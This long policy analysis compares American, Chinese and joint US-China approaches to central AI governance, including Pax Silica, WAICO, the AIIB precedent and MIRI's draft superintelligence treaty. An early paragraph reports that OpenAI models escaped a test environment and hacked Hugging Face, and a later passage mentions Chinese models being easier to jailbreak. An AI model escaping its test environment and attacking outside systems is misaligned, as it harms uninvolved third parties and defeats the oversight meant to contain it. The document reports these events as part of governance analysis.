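Kratsios also argued that governance must be local because people's needs differ. This is convincing for many uses of AI. A hospital in India and a bank in Argentina face different problems, and their own regulators understand those problems better than an international secretariat would. The argument is less convincing for the development of frontier models. By Kratsios's figures, more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American platforms live outside the United States, and their governments have no authority over how the companies train and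 test the models.

Some accidents also happen before there is any local use to regulate. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Hugging Face had not chosen to use those models. Both companies are American, so US authorities could deal with this case alone, but the same method could have worked against a company in another country.

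The administration does not apply its localism very strictly either. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the July 2025 executive order on AI exports sought worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models, though Kratsios said in New Delhi that the United States did not want to impose global standards. The two positions are compatible if other countries adopt American standards freely, but governance would still be less local than his principle suggests.

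The United States also worries that rivals will capture international bodies. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the January withdrawals partly by arguing that some organizations had come to serve actors whose agendas ran against America's. In AI the obvious actor is China. If each state has one vote, a rival can win a majority by courting many small governments. Weighting votes roughly by economic size, as the International Monetary Fund does, could reduce this danger, and a founding sponsor could also limit membership. Staying out makes capture easier because it leaves a rival with more influence over staff, budgets and drafts. Fear of capture is therefore at least as strong a reason for the United States to sponsor a body on its own terms as to refuse one.

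These arguments depend on a judgment that the dangers of AI are small. CSIS reports that Kratsios dismissed existential risk, the possibility of AI ending or permanently crippling humanity, as an "ideological fixation". Trump told the General Assembly that people who had wrongly predicted disaster from global warming were now making similar predictions about AI. Kovac (2026) notes in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change* that Trump's account of climate change was false. Even if it had been true, a failed prediction about the climate would be poor evidence about AI.

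Some people with much better information disagree with him. Ten days before Trump's speech, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow the improvement of their models and give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the fears overblown. All four have commercial interests at stake. Huang's company sells AI chips, and Kratsios has warned that safety rules entrench incumbents, which would include OpenAI and Anthropic. But outside evaluators would also constrain the executives who are asking for them.

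Trump had another reason, which Kovac summarizes as the belief that whoever masters the technology first wins. This is a good argument against limits that bind only American companies, but a weaker one against limits that also bind China, if each side can verify that the other is complying.

### What the United States will join

The administration objects to control by an international body but not to international cooperation that the administration convenes. At a Pax Silica summit in June 2026, Helberg listed questions about trusted AI and secure supply chains and said that "no country can answer those questions alone", according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Trump has also been willing to discuss AI directly with China's president, Xi Jinping.

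Pax Silica is the main example. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the minerals, energy, chips and factories that AI depends on. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), the first signatories of its declaration were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January. The European Commission signed for the EU on June 25, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August there were 25 signatories. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Germany, India, Argentina and Kazakhstan among the members.

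The grouping has produced three main documents.

| Document | Signatories | Content | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration (December 2025) | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Secure supply chains, investment screening, protection of sensitive technology | Shared beliefs and intentions |
| AI opportunity statement (June 2026) | 35 | Regulation that favors innovation, joint research, private investment, joint exports | Shared aims and plans |
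| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | 10 | Protection of AI technologies and infrastructure | Five working groups |

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is loosely worded throughout. Its signatories "encourage efforts", "seek" solutions and "intend" to cooperate. It sets up no secretariat, voting rules, dues or procedure for dealing with a member that does nothing. The text may also have changed to suit new members. The version in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* includes a sentence recalling Trump's call for American leadership in economic diplomacy, but the copy that Lithuania's government posted omits it.

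The June text, formally the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is even softer. Its signatories support a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and hope to export AI technology together. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. But the statement doesn't mention the UN or forbid signatories from joining a central AI body.

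The San Francisco Declaration of November 15 goes a little further. Its working groups cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) reports that a central aim is to stop sensitive knowledge from leaking out of the group. Neither the EU nor Kazakhstan was among the ten signatories, but this may only reflect who attended the event, which the State Department called a founders' retreat.

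Funding has also been slow to appear. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, from the Washington think tank ORF America, criticized the lack of clear and practical public-private partnerships so far and called for concrete investments by Pax Silica's first anniversary in December 2026.

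In Pax Silica, the United States proposes, recruits and promises to pay, but the grouping has no rules for it to accept. On the five-part test that Guey and colleagues use for institutions, the grouping would clearly earn a point for defined membership and perhaps another if the declaration counts as a charter. It also leaves out most of what a central AI body would do. None of the three documents provides for scientific assessment of AI risks, incident reporting or inspections of developers.

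### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

In August 2026 Reuters described a draft State Department letter that would make Pax Silica more demanding. The letter warned all 35 signatories of the June statement against joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it said, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. The draft did not name China, but its plain target was WAICO, which China had launched the month before.

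The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department would send it or whether officials would change it first. The department declined to comment on leaked documents. The letter is good evidence of what some officials wanted, but weaker evidence of settled policy. It would also have read an exclusivity condition into the declaration, which contains no such clause.

Kazakhstan was the immediate cause of concern. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in June, and about three weeks later the country signed WAICO's founding agreement. In late October it was still the only state in both, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* from RUSI, a London defense think tank.

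Kazakhstan needs technology from both great powers, but it depends on the United States for the most important technology, chips. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first arrived late because the country had to wait for an American export license. The government also plans a $10 billion data center complex with 100,000 processors, many of them from Nvidia. In return, Kazakhstan can offer critical minerals, which the United States wants in order to rely less on China. That gives it some room to refuse an ultimatum, more than a country with the same need for chips but no minerals would have.

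### A withheld sponsor or a veto

Whether the American refusal can stop a central AI body depends partly on where states try to build it. The United States has a formal veto in the Security Council and an effective one in forums that work by consensus, such as the G7, but no veto in the General Assembly. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Roytburg lists the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, among the speakers due to brief the Security Council the day after Trump's speech. American opposition did not prevent a new institution for scientific assessment, although a panel inside the UN is still much less than a central body.

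The United States can weaken a UN body by withholding money, even when other states outvote it. It pays the largest share of the UN's regular budget, assessed at 22%, and late or missing payments affect every part of the organization. Other states could avoid this by funding a new body separately, but they would then have to pay the American share themselves.

Pressure on other governments could matter more than money. In the earlier example, each of the six middle powers gained so little from a body of their own that a small threatened loss was enough to stop them. The draft letter makes this kind of threat against governments that join an initiative the State Department considers duplicative. Many of the most likely founders of a middle-power body, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and the EU, are already in Pax Silica. So is the Netherlands, the home of ASML, and *Pax Silica*,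 from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, lists Taiwan as a guest. A coalition that hoped to gain leverage from chip factories and their machines would be recruiting from among America's partners.

The State Department has not publicly made this threat against a body run by its allies. An organization that wrote testing standards would not duplicate Pax Silica, a supply-chain grouping, in any ordinary sense. The officials who drafted the letter were also worried about China. Joining Pax Silica has not led Europe to adopt the American view of regulation. Three months after the EU signed, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. The United States and China both declined to support the measures.

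The refusal most affects what a body could do after its founding. Only the US government can compel American developers to admit inspectors or stop training a model, so for those functions its refusal amounts to a veto. Developers could still share information voluntarily, and Altman and Amodei were due to address the Security Council on the same day as Bengio. But Trump had recently reminded AI companies of his administration's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" and singled out Amodei. The government had also already used export controls against Anthropic in June. A company that wanted to report its failures to an international body would have to consider how the White House might respond.

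## China as sponsor of the World AI Cooperation Organization

On July 16, 2026, 29 governments signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, less than a year after China proposed the organization. The United States was rejecting international control of AI during this period. WAICO is the best current evidence of what one great power can build without the other's participation.

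### From a proposal to a treaty

China began preparing for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in October 2023, when President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standardization in China, traces WAICO to two of those principles: respect for each state's sovereignty over its use of AI, and the development of AI as a public good under the UN. In July 2024, four months after adopting an American resolution on safe AI, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries acquire AI. More than 140 states, including the United States, co-sponsored the Chinese resolution.

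Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Three days earlier, the White House had published an AI Action Plan that called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The plan for WAICO moved faster after China and Zambia promoted AI training for developing countries at UN headquarters, according to Caixin Global.

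Xi took up the proposal himself on November 1, 2025, at the leaders' meeting of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, in Gyeongju, South Korea. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) treats that meeting as a step toward the organization's founding. President Trump had met Xi in the country two days earlier and flown home, so Xi could present China as the great power that still wanted to build institutions.

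Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China the following July, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Eight more countries signed on July 30 and 31, six of them through their embassies in Beijing.

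Signing a treaty usually commits a government only to consider ratifying it. China was the first member to ratify the agreement, almost four months after the ceremony. The Standing Committee of its legislature did so on November 6, in a one-sentence decision that appears in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). On November 9, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that 38 countries had become founding members, according to the Xinhua reporters 曹 and 孙 (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Guo still described the organization as one that China was setting up and had yet to bring into full operation.

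Russia followed on November 18, when its government accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China (Казаков, 2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). This suggests that China is the depositary, the government that keeps a treaty's papers and records who has joined.

### Members and absentees

Accounts of the membership differ slightly. The Chinese ministry's report of the ceremony names only five of the other signatories: Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. The count in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* adds up to 28. SESEC lists all 29, including Nicaragua, which the shorter count omits. SESEC also lists the eight later signatories, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the same eight in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a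 Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total is then 37, one fewer than Guo's figure in November.

| Region | Signed on July 16, 2026 | Signed on July 30 or 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
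| Latin America and Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

No member of the G7 or the EU is on the list, and neither are South Korea, Australia, Singapore or Switzerland. Several large developing countries are also missing, including India, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Mexico, Egypt and Turkey. Thailand is also absent, although its prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference about using AI against online fraud.

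India is the most important developing country missing from the list. The list includes every other country that belonged in 2025 to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group whose largest member is China. India has a disputed border with China, wants to speak for developing countries itself and has joined Pax Silica. Any of these could explain its decision.

SESEC quotes an estimate by a Chinese science-exchange center that WAICO's 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. By ordinary population figures, the members have about 40% of the world's people, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that. With India, the share would have been close to 60%. WAICO can fairly claim to represent a large part of humanity, but not the developing world as a whole without India.

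The absence of rich economies also limits what WAICO could make American developers do. China has the largest market among the members, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there, so they would have no Chinese sales to lose by ignoring WAICO's standards. American companies want access to the markets of Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but these are much smaller than the EU's.

### Organs and money

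Any state may join WAICO. Its founding agreement creates a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. According to SESEC, the Council may also set up working groups and subsidiary bodies and grant observer status to non-member countries and intergovernmental organizations.

This partly settles who would make decisions, which Guey and colleagues had found unclear in June. Who will pay is less clear. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), wrote in August that little was known about WAICO's funding or how it would work. Her comments appear in the institute's collection of expert views, *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). SESEC likewise described the leadership and governance as unfinished.

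The proposal scored one out of five on the institutional scale of Guey and colleagues. The organization now has two points, for its charter and its defined membership, and will earn a third once the Secretariat has staff. The remaining two points are for a budget and voting rules, and both bear directly on China's promise of equality. One vote per member would let the other members outvote China. Weighting votes by contribution would probably give China far more votes than anyone else. Consensus would treat members equally in form but let China block anything it disliked.

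### The case China makes

Chinese officials present WAICO first as a way to give developing countries access to AI. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi calls its founding a major move by China "to answer the call of the Global South". CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, also described it as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. American officials also talk about spreading AI, but they want other countries to buy American technology. China offers training and free models, and says recipients should choose their own path.

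At the launch Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. He also promised to open AI application centers with six regional and political blocs, including the African Union and ASEAN, and to install Mazu, a Chinese AI system for severe-weather warnings, in 30 countries. The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year. Spread evenly, that would give only seven or eight to each of the roughly 130 countries in the Group of 77, the main UN bloc of developing countries.

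Some members want more than training. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked in Shanghai for broader access to advanced models and computing power. China can help with models, because many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download and adapt. Guterres praised this policy at the conference and called open-source models essential for access. Computing power is harder for China to supply, because it has only about a tenth of the world's total, which its own developers need.

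Even the free models depend on companies continuing to give them away, and an agreement among governments to share AI does not by itself oblige a private company to publish anything. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, wrote in the CEIAS collection that open weights prevent Chinese developers from charging a lasting premium, and that fierce competition keeps reducing their margins. If these companies closed their best models to earn more, WAICO's members would lose much of what attracts them to the organization.

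China's other argument is about the equality of states. Guterres told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and WAICO addresses the gap in participation that Chesterman described. Thirteen African states have joined it as founding members, with a right to take part in its decisions. SESEC calls WAICO a developing-country counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI.

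China insists that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. WAICO's three announced priorities are training, matching countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, and supporting the UN by helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals. But WAICO is legally separate from the UN, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) described it as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system.

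These positions can be reconciled if the UN sets general aims and WAICO runs projects. The UN is short of money, and an organization outside it can keep working when the United States pays its dues late. However, the UN is building a network for AI training, which more than 20 countries, including China, have joined. Guterres also said the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development. China could have put its whole program into these UN efforts. By founding WAICO as well, it gained a headquarters in Shanghai and a larger say over the agenda.

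### Objections from outside

Michael Caster, who heads the global China program at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, argues in the CEIAS collection that China uses the language of "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions that it leads. He links WAICO to cyber sovereignty, the doctrine that each state may control its own digital space as it sees fit. He thinks that in practice this doctrine frees governments from human rights law and makes state control of information look normal.

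Respect for sovereignty only partly answers Caster's argument. An organization that respects sovereignty cannot force China's rules on anyone, and democracies such as Brazil, South Africa and Senegal can accept training in Shanghai without copying Chinese censorship, but Caster does not think force is needed. Institutions train officials, set technical standards and build networks, and over time these activities change what governments regard as good practice. Members could then promote the same approach in forums with more influence than WAICO.

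Caster's mechanism is plausible, but so far there is little evidence of it in WAICO, which has barely begun to work. He calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective. Kenya would be a good test because it is a founding member and, as Schwab and colleagues found, was drafting some of the strictest duties for AI providers in their sample. If Kenya kept those duties after several years of WAICO training, Caster's fear would look exaggerated. His argument would look much stronger if Kenya instead weakened them and adopted Chinese technical standards.

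Blablová is less worried about rules. She thinks commentators may be wrong to start from the idea that WAICO sets norms, since governance and standards are only part of its work. It looks to her like a way to bring together AI projects that China was already running with individual countries. The launch pledges support this reading, because China could have carried out all of them without a new organization.

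Blablová thinks a container can still be useful to China because it would give Beijing a wider set of partners, a group of governments that might support its positions at the UN, and new openings for Chinese AI companies. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. A health ministry that builds its services on a Chinese model takes on that model's limits and safeguards, even if no diplomat has negotiated them.

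This could make AI less safe. Blablová points to studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. But she notes that WAICO could improve matters by encouraging stricter safety tests. Chinese sponsorship would be valuable here because, although a coalition of middle powers could write such tests, only the Chinese government could require the developers of DeepSeek or Qwen to pass them.

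She also explains why governments might join without sharing China's views. American policy on access to advanced models has changed quickly. For example, the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, then relented. China may seem the steadier supplier to a government that needs reliable access. President Tokayev of Kazakhstan, whose country waited for an American license for its first supercomputer, offered in Shanghai to host WAICO's office for Central Asia.

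### A new forum or a central body

Of the four tasks of a sponsor, China has clearly done the first, proposing a body. It has also recruited many states, but no advanced economies. Its funding of the body is harder to judge. China has promised to fund its own programs and host the headquarters, but neither is the same as funding a common budget that the Council controls.

China was the first country to ratify the agreement, but it does not seem to have accepted any burdensome rules. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source development. None of these would oblige a Chinese company to delay or change a model. At the conference, Xi promised to improve China's laws and ethical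 guidelines so that AI stays controllable, a domestic commitment that no other member can enforce.

The Chinese government already requires companies to file many public AI services with regulators before launch. It could accept a real constraint by sharing the results of the regulators' reviews with the WAICO Secretariat, which would then have information about frontier models that no outsider has.

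The table below compares the work that SESEC and RCC describe with the ladder of functions and lists what a Chinese sponsor could contribute at each step.

| Function | WAICO's described work | What Chinese sponsorship could add |
|---|---|---|
| Forum and training | The core of its program | Money, teachers and a host city, which other states could also supply |
| Scientific assessment | Joint research, but no reports on risk | Data from Chinese developers |
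| Standards | Harmonizing technical standards | Adoption in widely used open models |
| Incident reporting | None | Reports from Chinese companies |
| Inspection | None | Access to Chinese data centers |
| Limits on development | None | Consent and enforcement inside China, but not in the United States |

WAICO has started with training, the work that least requires a great power. China's sponsorship made WAICO quick to found, but a coalition without China could probably have set up a training organization too. WAICO is therefore weak evidence that a central AI body needs a great power to found it. Middle powers could replace China's contribution on everything except incident reports, inspections and limits, which WAICO's program does not include.

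WAICO also does not yet meet the definition of a central body. It has the organs of one, at least on paper, but no recognized lead role in any part of AI governance, a field that already had more than a hundred organizations. No existing forum has handed over a function to it, and the United States, the EU, Japan and India have no reason to treat its decisions as authoritative.

WAICO may not even centralize China's own AI diplomacy. The six centers that Xi announced alongside it will serve blocs whose members overlap with WAICO's. People's Daily's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Foreign Ministry was promoting WAICO membership alongside a progress report on a separate Chinese action plan for AI training.

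This arrangement also weakens the incentive to join WAICO, because it reserves few benefits for members. Thailand and the Philippines can use a center for ASEAN without joining, and Nigeria and Egypt can do the same through the African Union. Sharing benefits with non-members does, however, fit China's message about public goods.

If WAICO's members adopted the voluntary standards that American and Chinese experts already write together at ISO and IEC, it would spread common rules to countries that have had little part in making them. But if WAICO wrote different standards for Chinese models and equipment, it would help create rival standards. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will lead to genuine pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice.

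### Why American allies joined the AIIB

China has overcome American opposition to a new institution before. In October 2013 Xi proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which lends money for projects such as railways and power lines. A year later, 21 Asian countries, including India, signed a preliminary agreement to create it. The Obama administration urged its allies to stay out, saying it doubted the bank would meet high standards of governance and environmental protection.

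The allies joined anyway. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join, less than five months after the preliminary agreement, and Germany, France and Italy followed within a week. Australia and South Korea, which had hesitated, applied by the end of the month. The bank began with 57 founding members and opened in January 2016. Canada joined in 2018, leaving the United States and Japan as the only large advanced economies outside the bank.

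About as much time has passed since WAICO's signing ceremony as passed between the AIIB's and Britain's announcement that it would join. WAICO has done worse, and its membership explains this at most partly. Russia, Iran and Myanmar were also founding members of the AIIB, and Germany still joined. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has made European governments less willing to join a new organization with it, but they still belong to many older ones alongside it.

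A better explanation is that the bank had something to offer rich countries. Members bought shares in an institution with $100 billion of capital, and companies from any country could compete for the contracts it financed, so a British engineering firm could win work on an Indonesian railway. WAICO's benefits go mostly to countries that need training, free models or a cheap supplier. Germany already has all the access it wants to these, so membership would bring it little except the chance to influence the organization from inside.

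Countries could also gain influence more easily at the AIIB than at WAICO. Governments that applied to the AIIB by March 2015 could help negotiate its charter, while a country that joins WAICO now does so under an agreement that is already finished. Voting power at the AIIB depended largely on shares, and China started with about 26% of the votes. It could block the most important decisions alone, because they needed a three-quarters majority, but it needed other members' support to win ordinary votes.

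The American objections to the AIIB were also easier for China to meet, because they were mostly about lending standards and China could draw on the World Bank's. China hired a retired World Bank lawyer, Natalie Lichtenstein, to help draft the charter, and the bank financed many of its early projects jointly with older development banks. No equally accepted standards exist for AI. Caster's objection is also about the place of human rights in digital governance, and China and the European democracies disagree on that principle itself.

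Joining a Chinese-led body carries more risk now than it did in 2015. Washington complained then about Britain's "constant accommodation" of China, but it had no competing institution and threatened no serious penalty. Today it has Pax Silica and controls on advanced chips, and American officials have drafted a letter warning partners not to join competing initiatives. Countries could borrow from several banks to build a railway, but most need American approval to get the best AI chips.

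Attitudes to China have changed, partly because of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. In 2023 a Canadian who ran the bank's communications resigned and said that Communist Party members dominated it. The bank denied this, but Canada suspended its participation. A government that worries about party influence over a development bank will probably worry more about an AI organization in Shanghai that trains officials and recommends software.

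India's record suggests that the difference lies partly in what each institution offers. Despite its quarrels with China, India is the AIIB's second-largest shareholder and has been its largest borrower, so it does not reject Chinese-led institutions on principle. The bank gives India loans and a substantial vote, while WAICO has yet to offer it anything of similar value.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) shows that a great power can bring its rival's allies into an institution that the rival opposes. But the AIIB became another lender in Asia rather than a central body, as the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank kept their roles.

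To attract the countries that joined the AIIB, WAICO would probably need something comparable to the bank's capital. The closest equivalent would be a shared pool of computing power, with access and votes in proportion to what each member contributed. Rich countries might find that worth joining, and poorer members have already asked for computing power. But the pool would need many advanced chips. China does not have that many to spare, and its rival, the United States, is best placed to withhold them.

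## The case for joint sponsorship by the United States and China

The United States can withhold the chips that WAICO would need to attract rich countries, and China can keep its developers out of any body the United States founds. Some writers therefore conclude that neither country can centralize AI governance alone and that the two must act together.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, published a draft treaty built on joint sponsorship by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, until researchers know how to make it safe. MIRI estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If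 both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. By this reasoning, an American halt would gain very little unless China joined, which would give the two countries enough time to bring in everyone else.

### Two members in charge

Under the draft, the United States and China would together perform all the functions of a sponsor. They would be the only initial members of an Executive Council that sets policy, appoints a director-general and adopts the budget. Only Council members would fund that budget. A technical body under the director-general would track chips and monitor training. The Council would act by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

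The main rule limits the computation used to train a model, measured in single steps of arithmetic called floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers could train freely below 10²² FLOP, would need approval between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could not go higher. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the sponsors would be banning their companies from training runs of a size that some had already completed.

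The drafters kept the Council small so that it could change the rules quickly. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after three years a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP could build what had once taken 27 times as much. The director-general could therefore change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both Council members approved it. However, because every decision would need both members' consent, each great power could still hold out for better terms after the body was created, as it had reason to do beforehand in the minimum coalition example.

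Other countries would join mainly to keep access to chips. Only members of the agreement could own clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, and exporters would normally have to refuse to sell AI chips to anyone else. This is a strong selective incentive in Olson's sense. But the United States and China could not provide it alone, since Taiwan makes most of the chips and the Netherlands makes the machines used to produce them. The drafters suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

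A country that stayed out of the agreement and kept building AI would face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on its data centers. That threat would be much less credible against France or Russia, which have nuclear weapons. The drafters concede that the permanent members of the UN Security Council would join only if the agreement suited their interests.

### How each side would check the other

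Each country would declare its large chip clusters within 120 days and update the list every 90 days. Any training run between the two limits would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. Inspectors would use cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work to tell whether a data center was training a new model or running a finished one, which the draft allows.

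Neither government would have to trust the technical body, which would pass everything it learned to both. Their intelligence agencies would make their own checks, and each side would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites, a provision borrowed from Cold War arms control. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers and place auditors in organizations that used to develop AI. Employees who reported cheating could get asylum abroad.

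The procedure for searching a suspected secret site is weaker. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the Council had approved the search by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each veto a search on their own territory. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it.

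The drafters could copy that default by letting a search proceed unless both members objected. Neither great power could then block a search alone. Without such a change, each would depend on its own spies to catch the other cheating, and its main way to punish cheating would be to start racing again.

### What nuclear history supports

The veto also divided the great powers in the first attempt to centralize control of nuclear technology. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed a UN authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines onward, and inspect the rest. No country could have used its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would have given them up once the controls were working.

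Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on the bombs first and controls later, and he wanted to keep the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet consent, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

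President Eisenhower tried again in December 1953 with a more modest idea, an agency to promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that nobody diverted the fuel to weapons. The Soviet Union at first refused to discuss this without a weapons ban. The United States began drafting a statute anyway with a few mostly Western governments, and the Soviet Union joined the negotiations in 1956. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was established in July 1957. It gave the United States some rules for a nuclear export trade that American companies hoped to lead, and it gave the Soviet Union a board seat and a say in that trade, without requiring either country to open its weapons program.

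The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was more clearly a joint product. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva that they chaired together. The Soviet Union mainly wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, and the United States gave up a plan for a nuclear-armed fleet with crews from its allies. In return, the United States reduced the risk that a growing number of nuclear states, including some of its allies, would draw it into a war.

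Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate toward disarmament. The treaty now has 191 members. India, Israel and Pakistan built weapons and never joined, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too.

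The plan with one sponsor failed and the two institutions backed by both powers succeeded, which is consistent with the case for joint sponsorship. But the plans also differed in how much they required of the two powers. Baruch's would have taken nuclear weapons away from the United States and kept the Soviet Union from building any. The IAEA and the NPT left both arsenals alone and mostly restricted other countries. This history alone doesn't show whether the later institutions succeeded because they had two sponsors or because they required so little of them.

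The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their own arsenals in 1972, through treaties between the two of them, and verified each other's compliance without an international inspectorate. The first treaty to cut their long-range arsenals, START I, took nine years of intermittent talks. MIRI's draft is meant to limit the two sponsors, as START did, and everyone else, as the NPT did, in a single agreement.

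In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, partly because the plan would have kept it behind the United States. In AI, the United States would probably give up more than China, because it holds about seven times as much computing power and a common limit on training would make much of that advantage useless for building better models. The drafters admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The United States would therefore be more likely than China to refuse.

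Political leaders in 1946 had also seen what the bomb did to two Japanese cities, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence, and Trump regards the predictions of disaster as exaggerated. AI chips are also harder to police than bomb fuel. The supply chain is narrow enough for inspectors to count new chips, but a hospital and a weapons laboratory can use the same ones. Inspectors also can't count the copies of a model once its weights have leaked. This is partly why the draft bans some research as well as large training runs.

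The NPT has survived four failures, which is a very good record by the standards of arms control. The drafters think that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, would be about as dangerous as an all-out nuclear war. If they are right, a ban on superintelligence would need a far better record than the NPT's, because it might not survive even one failure.

### What the two governments have agreed

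Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Trade negotiators then took up the subject, and in September China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

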